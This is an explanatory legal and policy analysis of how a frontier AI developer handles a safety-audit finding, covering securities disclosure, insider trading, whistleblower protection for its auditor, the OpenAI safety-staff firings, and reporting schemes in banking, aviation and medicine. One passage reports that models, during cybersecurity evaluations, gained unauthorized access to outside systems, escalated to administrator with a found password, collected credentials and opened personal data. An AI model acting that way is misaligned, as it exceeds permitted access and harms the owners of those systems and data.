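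Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") is the rule people usually have in mind when they say a listed company can't tell a regulator something before it tells the market. The SEC adopted it in 2000 because companies were giving analysts and big investors news before everyone else. A company that intentionally gives material, nonpublic information to someone the rule covers must publish the information at the same time, or promptly if the disclosure was accidental.

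But the rule covers only disclosures to market professionals, such as brokers, investment advisers and fund managers, and to shareholders who could foreseeably trade on the information. California's Office of Emergency Services, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are neither, so the company can tell them before the public. The rule would cover disclosures to a state pension fund that owns the company's shares, even though the fund is also a public body.

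METR isn't a market professional either, though a member of its staff might own shares. The company can deal with that by getting an express promise of confidentiality, because Regulation FD exempts disclosures to anyone who has made one. The promise doesn't have to be in writing, but it would be foolish to rely on a conversation. The company should also check who else will read the report, because Regulation FD might cover disclosure to a consultant who advises a hedge fund on AI, unless the consultant has promised confidentiality too.

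### What evaluators can do with inside information

Evaluators already hold information that investors don't have. For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received an unredacted draft of the company's internal review and answers to a checklist that it couldn't publish. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on nonpublic material, concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D was very low. METR (2026) published that assessment in May, six months before Anthropic's shares began trading, so investors could read it. If a company were already listed, an evaluator who knew about such a conclusion before publication might be holding inside information.

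A promise of secrecy may not legally bar an evaluator from trading on what it learns. In 2004 the investor Mark Cuban sold his shares in the search company Mamma.com after its chief executive told him about a planned share sale. A Texas judge dismissed the SEC's insider-trading case, reasoning that a promise to keep information secret isn't necessarily a promise not to use it. An appeals court revived the case without settling that question, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. The contract with METR should therefore forbid both disclosure and trading.

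The ban on insider trading probably extends beyond the developer's own shares. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company and bought options in Incyte, a similar firm. A San Francisco jury found him liable for insider trading in 2024, and he appealed. A finding that could lead the government to withdraw a major model might move the shares of the developer's chip supplier or a competitor, so insider trading is a risk even if the developer isn't listed.

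The STOCK Act, a 2012 federal law, confirms that insider-trading rules apply to government employees, so CAISI's staff can't trade on what they learn at work. Even so, the company should mark the report as possibly containing inside information, so officials know to limit who reads it.

### Delays for cyber incidents

Under a 2023 rule, a listed company must file a public report within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material, and it can't unreasonably delay that decision. The example finding isn't a cybersecurity incident, because nobody compromised the company's systems or data, but the theft of the high-scoring model's weights probably would be.

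The company can delay the filing only if the US attorney general tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the attorney general can extend it by another 30, then by a further 60 in extraordinary cases involving national security. AT&T used this procedure in 2024 after hackers stole call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. A request from CAISI or California to wait would not permit a delay. A developer that needs one should contact the FBI, which handles these requests for the Justice Department, as soon as it suspects that the incident is material.

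### The stricter European rule

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a company that has sought or approved trading of its shares on an EU market has a general duty to publish inside information as soon as possible. A company listed only on Nasdaq doesn't have this duty, though the regulation's ban on insider dealing can apply if others trade its shares on certain European markets.

The EU test for future events also differs from the one in *Basic*. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), a case about the early departure of Daimler's chief executive, the EU's Court of Justice required a realistic prospect that an event would occur, and refused to lower that threshold for events that would have a large effect on the share price. A 10% chance of a withdrawal might therefore fall short, however much it would move the share price. But the three early starts have already happened, so they can be inside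 information on their own if they would be likely to affect the price significantly.

The company can delay publication to protect its legitimate interests if it keeps the information confidential, but since June 2026 it can't delay if the information contradicts its latest public communication on the same subject. The example finding contradicts the published framework, so an EU-listed developer would probably have to publish it or show that it wouldn't significantly affect the price of its securities. The developer could still share the finding confidentially with a regulator or evaluator who needs it for their work.

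### What changes with a stock listing

Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies too, so it already barred Anthropic from misleading investors when the company raised $65 billion from private investors in May (Anthropic 2026). The company's public offering in November added other duties.

The most important liability is for the prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers. If the registration statement that contains it has a materially false statement or omits a material fact that the law required, buyers who can trace their shares to the offering can sue. The Court noted in *Macquarie* that this liability extends to pure omissions. Buyers don't have to prove intent to deceive, as they would under Rule 10b-5. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company has no such defense. Damages can't exceed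 the offering price, which Anthropic (2026) set at $83 a share. Anthropic sold or helped sell 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion.

Courts judge a registration statement as of the date it takes effect. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, and the SEC declared it effective the next day. If the company's auditors had reported a serious lapse that week, its lawyers would have had to check the filing against the finding before the sale. A lapse that began and came to light in December would not make a November prospectus false.

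The law also limits what a company can say while it prepares an offering, to stop it from promoting the shares outside the official document. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft in June, it gave no price or number of shares and cited the rule that permits such short notices. These limits don't prevent a company from sending CAISI a confidential safety report, because the report isn't an attempt to sell anything. They also don't rule out all public statements about safety. Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on October 15, 11 days before it made its filing public. But if a company boasted in a post that outside experts had approved its controls, that could look like promotion, so lawyers should read such a post first.

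After listing, the company must file regular reports, traditionally annual and quarterly ones, and its chief executive and finance chief must certify them. It also needs procedures that get important information to the people who write those reports. First American, an insurance company, failed to do this in 2019. After a journalist told it that a fault was exposing customers' documents, it issued a public statement. Its senior executives did not know at the time that security staff had found the fault months earlier and left it unrepaired. The company paid the SEC a $487,616 penalty. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its audit findings go to the board's safety committee but never reach the staff who prepare its SEC filings.

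### What Anthropic told investors about safety

A company that registers with the SEC has to answer the form's questions and avoid misleading readers, but it doesn't have to publish everything it knows. Before Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared, WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) predicted that a frontier developer's registration would compel a legally enforceable account of how it operates and what risks its systems pose. After the filing appeared, Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026) overstated the duty by describing SEC disclosure as a place where companies are "legally bound to tell the whole truth". The filing's cover warns that the SEC has not vouched for the document's accuracy or adequacy.

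The filing does contain real incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that four models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

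The wording in Anthropic's filing often avoids the mistake alleged against Alphabet. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a warning that safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", so investors know this has already happened. Anthropic also says it could lose visibility into its own operations as Claude does more of the work, and may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

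Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will host embedded outside evaluators whether or not its competitors do, but won't slow development alone. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, thinks monitoring and reporting failures is still the company's weakness, because insiders in past corporate scandals knew about problems long before outsiders did. He notes that Anthropic itself says its monitoring doesn't cover all deployments.

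Mills doesn't mention an internal audit of safety controls, though a short news story about a 300-page document could easily leave one out. Investors who know about the hacking incidents still can't tell how often staff skip a required check, but a finding like the one in the example would show them.

According to Lansing, Anthropic also told investors that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny. This is a fair complaint about being more open than competitors. It also gives shareholders notice that openness may cost them money, which makes it harder for them to claim later that a safety report surprised them.

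### Handling both disclosures together

The company should run the regulator's report and the investor question in parallel, using the same facts. The steps fit the board's timetable of 24 hours for urgent legal checks and 30 days for a vote:

1. On the first day, the general counsel tells the people responsible for SEC filings about the finding. Everyone who knows about it stops trading, and the company suspends any share buyback it can lawfully stop.
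2. Within 24 hours, the lawyers look for statements that the finding contradicts, including the framework's web page, draft filings and notes for investor calls. Nobody repeats those statements.
3. Before the board votes, the lawyers and finance staff record whether they think the finding is material, with the range of possible costs and the reasons that numbers can't capture. They also check SEC forms, exchange rules and any European listing.
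4. The company sends any mandatory report by its legal deadline, even if it hasn't settled the investor question. Before a voluntary report goes to METR, METR promises not to disclose the information or trade on it. The promise can't stop anyone from going to the SEC, whose whistleblower rules protect such reports.
5. If the company must tell investors, it publishes the facts to everyone at once. If not, it prepares a short statement in case the finding leaks.
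6. The lawyers reconsider the decision if a regulator opens an investigation, if the estimated cost changes, and before each periodic report or share sale.

The company's accounts to CAISI and to shareholders can differ in detail, but they mustn't conflict. If the company told CAISI that it had found "a serious failure of a catastrophic-risk control" and told shareholders about "a minor scheduling issue", a plaintiff who obtained both accounts would have strong evidence that the company knew it was misleading shareholders. The company can leave the biological score and the description of the access system out of the investor version. As in the open summary, it should still disclose that staff used a model above the risk threshold before its evaluation was complete.

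## When the auditor reports without the company's consent

Suppose the board committee votes to repair the access system but report nothing. The head of audit thinks this is wrong and considers sending the example report to an outside body herself. Her safety would depend mostly on who receives it. California law gives her real protection if she sends it to the attorney general, and probably if she sends it to CAISI, but almost none if she sends it to METR or a journalist.

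### What binds an auditor to silence

An auditor normally signs a confidentiality agreement when she joins. Even without one, an employee has a duty not to misuse her employer's confidential information, and trade-secret law applies to everyone. If she breaches any of these obligations, the company can fire her, sue her for damages and ask a court to make her return its documents.

The threat of losing shares can be stronger than the threat of a lawsuit. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

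The Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, also forbid auditors to disclose confidential information to unauthorized parties unless they have a legal or professional responsibility to do so. Another standard requires auditors who find a legal violation to report it to those with authority to act, as laws and company policies specify. Because SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report a broken framework, the natural recipient is the board rather than the attorney general. A head of audit who thinks management has accepted too much risk must also tell the board, but she isn't responsible for resolving the risk.

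Read literally, the standards leave a gap, because whistleblower laws usually give an employee a right to report rather than a responsibility to do so. The institute seems unlikely to discipline a member for a report the law protects, but the standards' wording doesn't rule it out.

### What each law protects

The California rows below are based on the text of SB 53 in AGORA and the California Legislature's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026), the state's general whistleblower law. The Illinois row is based on METR's summary. "Risk staff" means employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

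| | Who | What they can report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Risk staff | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a violation of SB 53 | Attorney general; a federal authority; a superior; risk staff who can investigate or fix the problem | Lawsuit, injunction, legal fees |
| **Labor Code 1102.5** | All employees | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency; a superior; an employee who can investigate or fix the problem | Lawsuit, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
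| **Illinois SB 315** (from 2027) | Risk staff; other employees for violations of the act | Much as in California | Attorney general; emergency agency; a federal authority; a superior; for violations, possibly anyone | Lawsuit under the state's whistleblower act |
| **EU Whistleblower Directive** | Workers, contractors, directors, shareholders and others with a work connection | A breach of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | An internal channel; a competent authority; the public in limited cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
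| **Federal trade-secret immunity** | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | A US government official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Immunity from trade-secret claims only |
| **Sarbanes-Oxley Act** | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Securities fraud and some other frauds; violations of SEC rules | A federal agency; Congress; a superior | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses |

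Breaking a published framework violates SB 53, so any employee can report the three early starts in the example finding under section 1102.5 without showing that anyone was in danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this the law's major success, because it greatly increases the number of safety problems employees can report to the authorities. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, so it doesn't matter whether a court later finds three violations, one or none.

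Section 1102.5 also applies when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for auditors, and when the recipient already knows about the violation. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), a nightclub owner fired a worker who had complained to him about unpaid wages. The California Supreme Court held that she had "disclosed" a violation even though he presumably knew that he hadn't paid her. An AI developer therefore couldn't defend firing its auditor by saying that she had told the committee nothing new.

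If she sues, she must first show that her report contributed to the company's decision to fire her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Under SB 53, a judge deciding whether to temporarily block a dismissal must consider how the dismissal would affect other risk staff, and any order blocking it stays in force during an appeal.

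The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum penalty for retaliation at only $10,000 per violation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) mentions civil penalties of up to $1 million alongside the employee's right to sue, but SB 53 attaches those penalties to other failures, such as when a developer doesn't file a required report or follow its own framework.

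Lawyers also disagree about damages. Greenberg Traurig thinks risk staff can recover them for any harm. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes SB 53 for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and predicts lawsuits over what relief is available. SB 53's whistleblower section lists injunctions and legal fees but not damages. Since its remedies add to those in other laws, the auditor should also sue under section 1102.5.

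### Who falls outside the California rules

Contractors are the largest group left out. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments excluded contractors, board members and most staff. Section 1102.5 doesn't cover contractors either, though the Institute for Law & AI thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

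When a head of audit brings in outside specialists, as Gomez and colleagues recommend, the specialist who best understands the biological evaluation may have no protection if he reports that staff skipped it. The director who dissented in the board's vote would be in a similar position.

It is also unclear whether an internal auditor counts as risk staff. The Institute for Law & AI expects the definition to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a company could argue that an auditor assesses controls, not risks. The better view is that someone who tests whether dangerous-capability evaluations take place is helping to manage the risk. The auditor can avoid this argument for the three early starts by relying on section 1102.5, but she would need risk-staff status to be protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

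Large developers must also give risk staff an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to officers and directors. Anonymity would help an engineer whom the auditors never interviewed, but it would do little for the head of audit, because only a handful of people know what is in her report and the law doesn't explicitly bar the company from trying to find out who used the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation, so she can use it properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires her.

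### Trade secrets and copied documents

Section 1102.5 doesn't stop an employer from acting against an employee who reveals trade secrets or breaches attorney-client privilege, an exception that matters at an AI company. SB 53's protection for risk staff has no such exception, so an auditor has another reason to want to be classed as risk staff.

Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A company must mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements, or refer in them to a policy that does. It can't collect extra damages or legal fees under the federal trade-secret statute from an employee it failed to notify.

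The immunity covers trade-secret claims. It doesn't stop the company from firing the auditor or excuse her for breaking into a system to get the document. If she sent CAISI the test questions because she wanted experts to assess the model, the company could also argue that the immunity doesn't apply because she wasn't "solely" reporting a violation.

Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank then called BofI, copied internal files and reported suspected violations to federal regulators. The bank sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. In 2017 a federal judge let him argue that public policy protected him, but his defense depended partly on whether he had taken more than he reasonably needed. A jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2022, roughly seven years after he left the bank. The head of audit would be safer if she told the authorities which records to ask for and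 copied as little as possible.

### Going to the SEC

The auditor may also be able to report to the SEC, because the example company has public shareholders. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015 against KBR, the defense contractor from the privilege case. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could face discipline if they discussed their interviews without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one the statement had silenced, but KBR still paid $130,000. An audit unit that uses similar wording in its interviews runs the same legal risk.

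The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would protect the auditor if she reasonably believed that the company was deceiving investors. The early starts alone aren't enough, but she would have good grounds for that belief if the company repeated its annual-report claim about biological evaluations after the board had read the finding. An employee who reports to the SEC can also use the Dodd-Frank Act, which provides double back pay.

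The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million, but it generally excludes internal auditors, compliance staff and people at outside firms hired for such work. Otherwise they could profit from problems that the company had paid them to find, and might skip the internal process. They can still qualify for an award if:

- they reasonably believe that the SEC needs the information to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or investors;
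- they reasonably believe that the company is acting in a way that will impede an investigation; or
- at least 120 days have passed since they gave the information to the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or their supervisor.

The SEC's 120-day waiting period can also start when an auditor receives the information, if the circumstances indicate that the company's audit committee, chief legal officer, chief compliance officer or the auditor's supervisor already knew it. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties who had reported internally and went to the SEC after the company took no action for 120 days.

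If the head of audit sent the example finding to the committee on May 1, the period would end on August 29. By then the repair due on June 30 and the July test should both be done, so she would know whether the company had kept its word. The wait affects only the award, so she can report to the SEC on the first day and still be protected from retaliation. She shouldn't wait if investors are about to buy shares relying on a false statement.

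### Lawyers on the audit team

A lawyer on the team has much less freedom. California requires lawyers to keep their clients' secrets, with a narrow exception for preventing a crime that is likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. Breaking a framework carries a civil penalty, so the exception wouldn't cover the early starts. The lawyer can take the matter to the board or resign, but can't send the report to the attorney general without the company's consent.

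Federal rules are more permissive for lawyers who do securities work. These lawyers may tell the SEC about a material violation if they reasonably believe this is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The SEC maintains that its rule overrides stricter state rules, but a California lawyer who relied on it could face a dispute with the state bar.

Someone with a law degree who works purely as an auditor is in a better position, because the duty comes from acting as the company's lawyer. The distinction becomes hard to draw if the general counsel directs the audit. In that case the company could also claim that the ordinary auditors' papers are privileged, and section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who breaches the privilege. Putting lawyers in charge would therefore weaken the auditors' right to report, even unintentionally. Under the two-track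 method, the head of audit can report the facts in her own document without disclosing the lawyers' memo.

### Protection in Illinois, Europe and Congress

Illinois may protect disclosures to the widest range of recipients. SB 315 amends the state's whistleblower act to forbid retaliation for a good-faith disclosure of any violation of SB 315. Because this provision doesn't list permitted recipients, METR thinks it may cover disclosures to the press or the public. The law isn't in force yet, so no court has ruled on this. An auditor who works in California would also struggle to rely on it.

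The EU directive covers far more people than California's rules do, including contractors and job applicants, and extends to colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report. It treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful if the disclosure is necessary and the report meets the directive's conditions. A worker can go public if the authorities haven't acted within the deadline, usually three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. METR says employees whose contracts are under EU law can enforce these protections, so an auditor in the company's Paris office would benefit more than one in San Francisco.

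The European AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers. Anyone can use it to send the Office information, but doing so doesn't by itself protect a Californian employee in a Californian court.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and they added protection for contractors. The House passed its version of that bill in July, and the American Subcontractors Association expected no vote on a compromise until after the November elections (*FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The proposal won't protect an auditor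 unless the final bill includes it and becomes law.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that the federal standard is broader than SB 53's, which they say protects safety disclosures only above the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. That is true of reports about dangers, but the example auditor could report the broken framework under SB 53 without meeting any such threshold. The federal bill would help her more if the company had never promised to evaluate the models, because then there might be no violation to report.

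### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a program manager. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the firings on October 1.

OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and that it didn't link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. On October 9, the company posted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It didn't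 specify what any of the three had done.

The researchers each gave a different account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department hadn't completed her request to remove it.
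- Balesni said he believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor, and the letter said that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

In a letter published on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a news site, and any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that the company would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or reducing outside auditors' access.

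Both sides agree that OpenAI said it dismissed the three over how they handled information, and that Korbak dealt with METR as part of his job. They disagree about whether the stated reason was the real one. The public can't judge, because it hasn't seen the policies, the messages or the findings of the company's investigation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company could have had an ordinary security reason to object, though that wouldn't explain Wang's account.

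In mid-November, OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors, so the break with METR that the researchers feared hadn't happened by then. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's staff now speak less freely to those assessors.

### Whether the law should protect reports to private evaluators

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, reserved judgment on the firings because he didn't know what the three had shared or with whom. But he wrote that California protects whistleblowers who report internally or to the government or law enforcement. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organizations, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" such protection.

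Nolan seems right about current California law. METR isn't a government agency, and even the six METR staff with employee-like access at Anthropic aren't employees who could receive internal reports under section 1102.5. He also concludes that the OpenAI researchers probably wouldn't qualify for whistleblower protection on the known facts. Any concerns they had raised with managers about violations of law would be a separate matter.

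Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, and promised to demand transparency from the company. Wang argued that the firings were a warning to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Sayidali and colleagues had made a similar point in August about a safety executive whom OpenAI fired within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues argue that outsiders can almost never prove retaliation in such cases, and that this alone discourages others from speaking.

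Bullock's position makes sense when an employee picks an outside group on her own. Anyone can found an AI safety organization, and the law would have to specify which ones may receive a company's secrets. Government officials face criminal penalties for leaking those secrets, while a private group may not have promised to keep them confidential. His position is less convincing when the company has chosen the evaluator, signed a confidentiality agreement and told an employee to answer questions. If Korbak's account is accurate, he had to guess how candid he was allowed to be, and the penalty for guessing wrong was dismissal. Protecting honest answers within the agreed scope would solve that problem without opening the company's files to every group that asks.

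### The example finding and four recipients

The **attorney general** is the safest recipient. He can enforce SB 53, the early starts are a suspected violation of it, and the law names him as a recipient for risk staff. The auditor could write:

> I am confidentially reporting a suspected violation of SB 53. Staff used 3 of 12 frontier models before completing the biological-risk evaluation that the company's published framework requires. One of the 3 later scored above the company's risk threshold. I can tell you which records show the dates.

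The letter contains no test questions, no legal advice and probably no trade secrets, so the exceptions in section 1102.5 shouldn't apply. The attorney general's annual reports on such disclosures must not compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that the law doesn't guarantee confidentiality or anonymity to someone who contacts the attorney general. The company will probably guess who wrote the letter anyway.

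A **safety institute** is a weaker choice legally, though its experts would understand the finding better. CAISI is part of a federal agency, so it should count as a "government agency" under section 1102.5 and as a "federal authority" under SB 53, which doesn't define the term. Her letter should say that it reports a suspected violation, as the one above does, because section 1102.5 and the trade-secret immunity both depend on that. She might also send the letter to the attorney general. The UK AI Security Institute is riskier because the federal immunity covers only disclosures to American officials, and a California court might not treat a foreign body as a government agency under section 1102.5.

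If the auditor sends the report to METR without the company's permission, the company can probably fire her lawfully and sue her for breach of contract. METR's promise of confidentiality to the company wouldn't protect her, because it doesn't authorize her to choose what METR sees. If the company has assigned her to work with METR, she should get the scope in writing and ask before going beyond it. Korbak's experience suggests that she should also keep a copy of the answer.

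The nearest precedent for reporting to a journalist is *Tides v. Boeing* (2011). Boeing fired two internal auditors who had given a Seattle newspaper information about weak computer controls. The Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't protect them, because it covers reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors but not to the press. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 don't list journalists either. California's shield law would let the reporter refuse to name the auditor without being held in contempt, but it wouldn't stop the company from firing her if it worked out that she was the source, as it probably would if only a few people had read the finding.

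## Reporting laws in banking, aviation and medicine that could be copied

The head of audit in the example has to choose her recipient carefully because nobody wrote an AI law for reports like hers. Banks, airlines, hospitals and accountants have had laws for such reports for years. Some protect the report itself, so that a company loses less by sending it. Others require a person inside or close to the company to report, or protect that person if they do. None would remove every obstacle the example company faces, and several have failed in instructive ways.

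### Privileged papers and bank supervisors

In most federal appeals courts, a company that shows privileged papers to an agency can no longer withhold them from others, but Congress has exempted banks from this rule since October 2006. Under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, a bank that gives information to a federal or state supervisor or a foreign banking authority "for any purpose" in the course of supervision keeps any privilege it can claim against others.

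Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that this lets banks give their regulators privileged information without losing the privilege. Federal agencies can also share privileged material with one another without waiving the privilege.

If a similar law covered CAISI, the example company could send it the lawyers' memo, and the shareholder who sued in California couldn't use that disclosure to obtain the memo. The law would not protect the audit report, which was never privileged.

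A law of this kind has to name the right recipients. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in 2011, section 1828(x) didn't mention it. According to Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information*, the bureau argued that Congress had meant to treat it like the other supervisors. Congress settled the matter in December 2012 by adding the bureau to the section by name. An AI law should likewise name CAISI, because the words "supervisory or regulatory process" wouldn't cover it, and neither would the dropped clause of Rule 502.

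Section 1828(x) also doesn't settle whether a supervisor can compel a bank to show it privileged papers. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* says regulators can interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full and examine their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues the opposite. A safety institute that works by agreement would avoid this dispute because it can't compel disclosure.

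According to the law firm K&L Gates, banks may also benefit from the bank examination privilege, a protection other companies lack. It covers a supervisor's opinions and recommendations so that examiners and banks can speak frankly. The privilege belongs to the supervisor and doesn't cover plain facts, and a court can override it for a good enough reason. In the example, it might keep CAISI's criticism of the planned repair out of a lawsuit, but not the dates when staff started using the models.

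There is little direct evidence that banks share more because of section 1828(x), since examiners can already demand most of what they want. There is better evidence that confidential reporting isn't enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had criticized its internal audit the previous May and knew a great deal about its problems, but they acted too slowly. Depositors and investors couldn't press the bank to fix those problems because they had never seen the findings.

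This secrecy protects banks from runs, in which news of a serious weakness leads depositors to withdraw their money, which can destroy the bank. AI developers do not face that risk, so a legislature could copy the protection for privileged papers without also keeping secret whether the company has fixed the problem.

### Voluntary reports in aviation

A pilot who descends below her assigned altitude can report the mistake through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which an airline sets up by agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and usually a union. She normally has about 24 hours to report it. A committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA reads the report and decides by consensus what to do. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA normally won't fine her or suspend her license. The committee rejects reports that involve crimes, deliberate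 falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is a closer match for audit findings because it covers violations by the airline itself. The airline must report the violation before the FAA learns of it, stop it immediately and propose a lasting fix. If the violation was inadvertent and the fix is satisfactory, the FAA closes the case without a penalty. Under a similar program in California, the example company could avoid a fine of up to $3 million by reporting its three early starts and blocking early access.

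Both programs keep reports from the public under Part 193, which the FAA created in *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001). The statute behind it overrides FOIA and binds the FAA, as well as other agencies and private parties that receive the information from the FAA (Counsel Stack, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*). Before protecting information, the FAA must find, among other things, that it was provided voluntarily, that it concerns safety or security, and that disclosure would discourage others from providing it (eCFR, *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*). A company can propose its own program (eCFR, *How may I submit safety or security information and have it protected*).

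A rule like Part 193 would fill a gap for CAISI. FOIA's exemption for business information probably doesn't cover the early starts, because they aren't commercial. That exemption did keep the nuclear operators' reports in *Critical Mass* secret. Under Part 193, though, the test is whether information concerns safety, so the company wouldn't need to argue that a broken safety rule was a business secret.

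Part 193 offers much less protection in a lawsuit, because it doesn't bind an airline that holds its own copy of a report. After a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, killing 49 people, victims' families asked the airline for its ASAP reports. A federal court ordered Comair to produce them, finding that Congress had not created a privilege against such requests. But in 1997, a federal judge in Florida had recognized a limited privilege for American Airlines' reports after a crash near Cali, Colombia. An AI developer relying on a rule modeled on Part 193 couldn't predict whether a court would recognize a privilege for its reports.

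Leniency toward companies that disclose their own violations can also go wrong. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s past the deadline for inspecting them for cracks. It said it had stopped, and the FAA accepted the disclosure, but the planes made another 1,451 flights before Southwest had inspected them all. Six had cracks. Two FAA inspectors told Congress in 2008 that a supervisor had been too close to the airline. Southwest paid $7.5 million in 2009 to settle the case. The program got the violation reported, but it failed because nobody checked promptly that the violation had ended.

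The employee programs have a mixed record too. The one for American Airlines' pilots lapsed in 2008 when the union and management couldn't agree on how far to protect pilots from company discipline. In 2009, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA was missing much of the programs' benefit, partly because it did too little to look for national trends in the reports. The FAA and the industry credit their joint safety work, which uses such reports, with helping to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Airlines also improved training and installed better warning systems in those years, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed.

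### Hospitals and a certified private recipient

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is the closest model for sharing findings with an evaluator such as METR, because it protects reports to private organizations, while the banking and airline laws protect reports to government agencies. Congress wanted a confidential system that would not punish participants, according to the American Health Law Association (2022). Hospitals send accounts of errors and near misses to a patient safety organization, which studies them and advises on how to prevent more. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (Federal Register, 2008) contains the rule that implemented this voluntary program.

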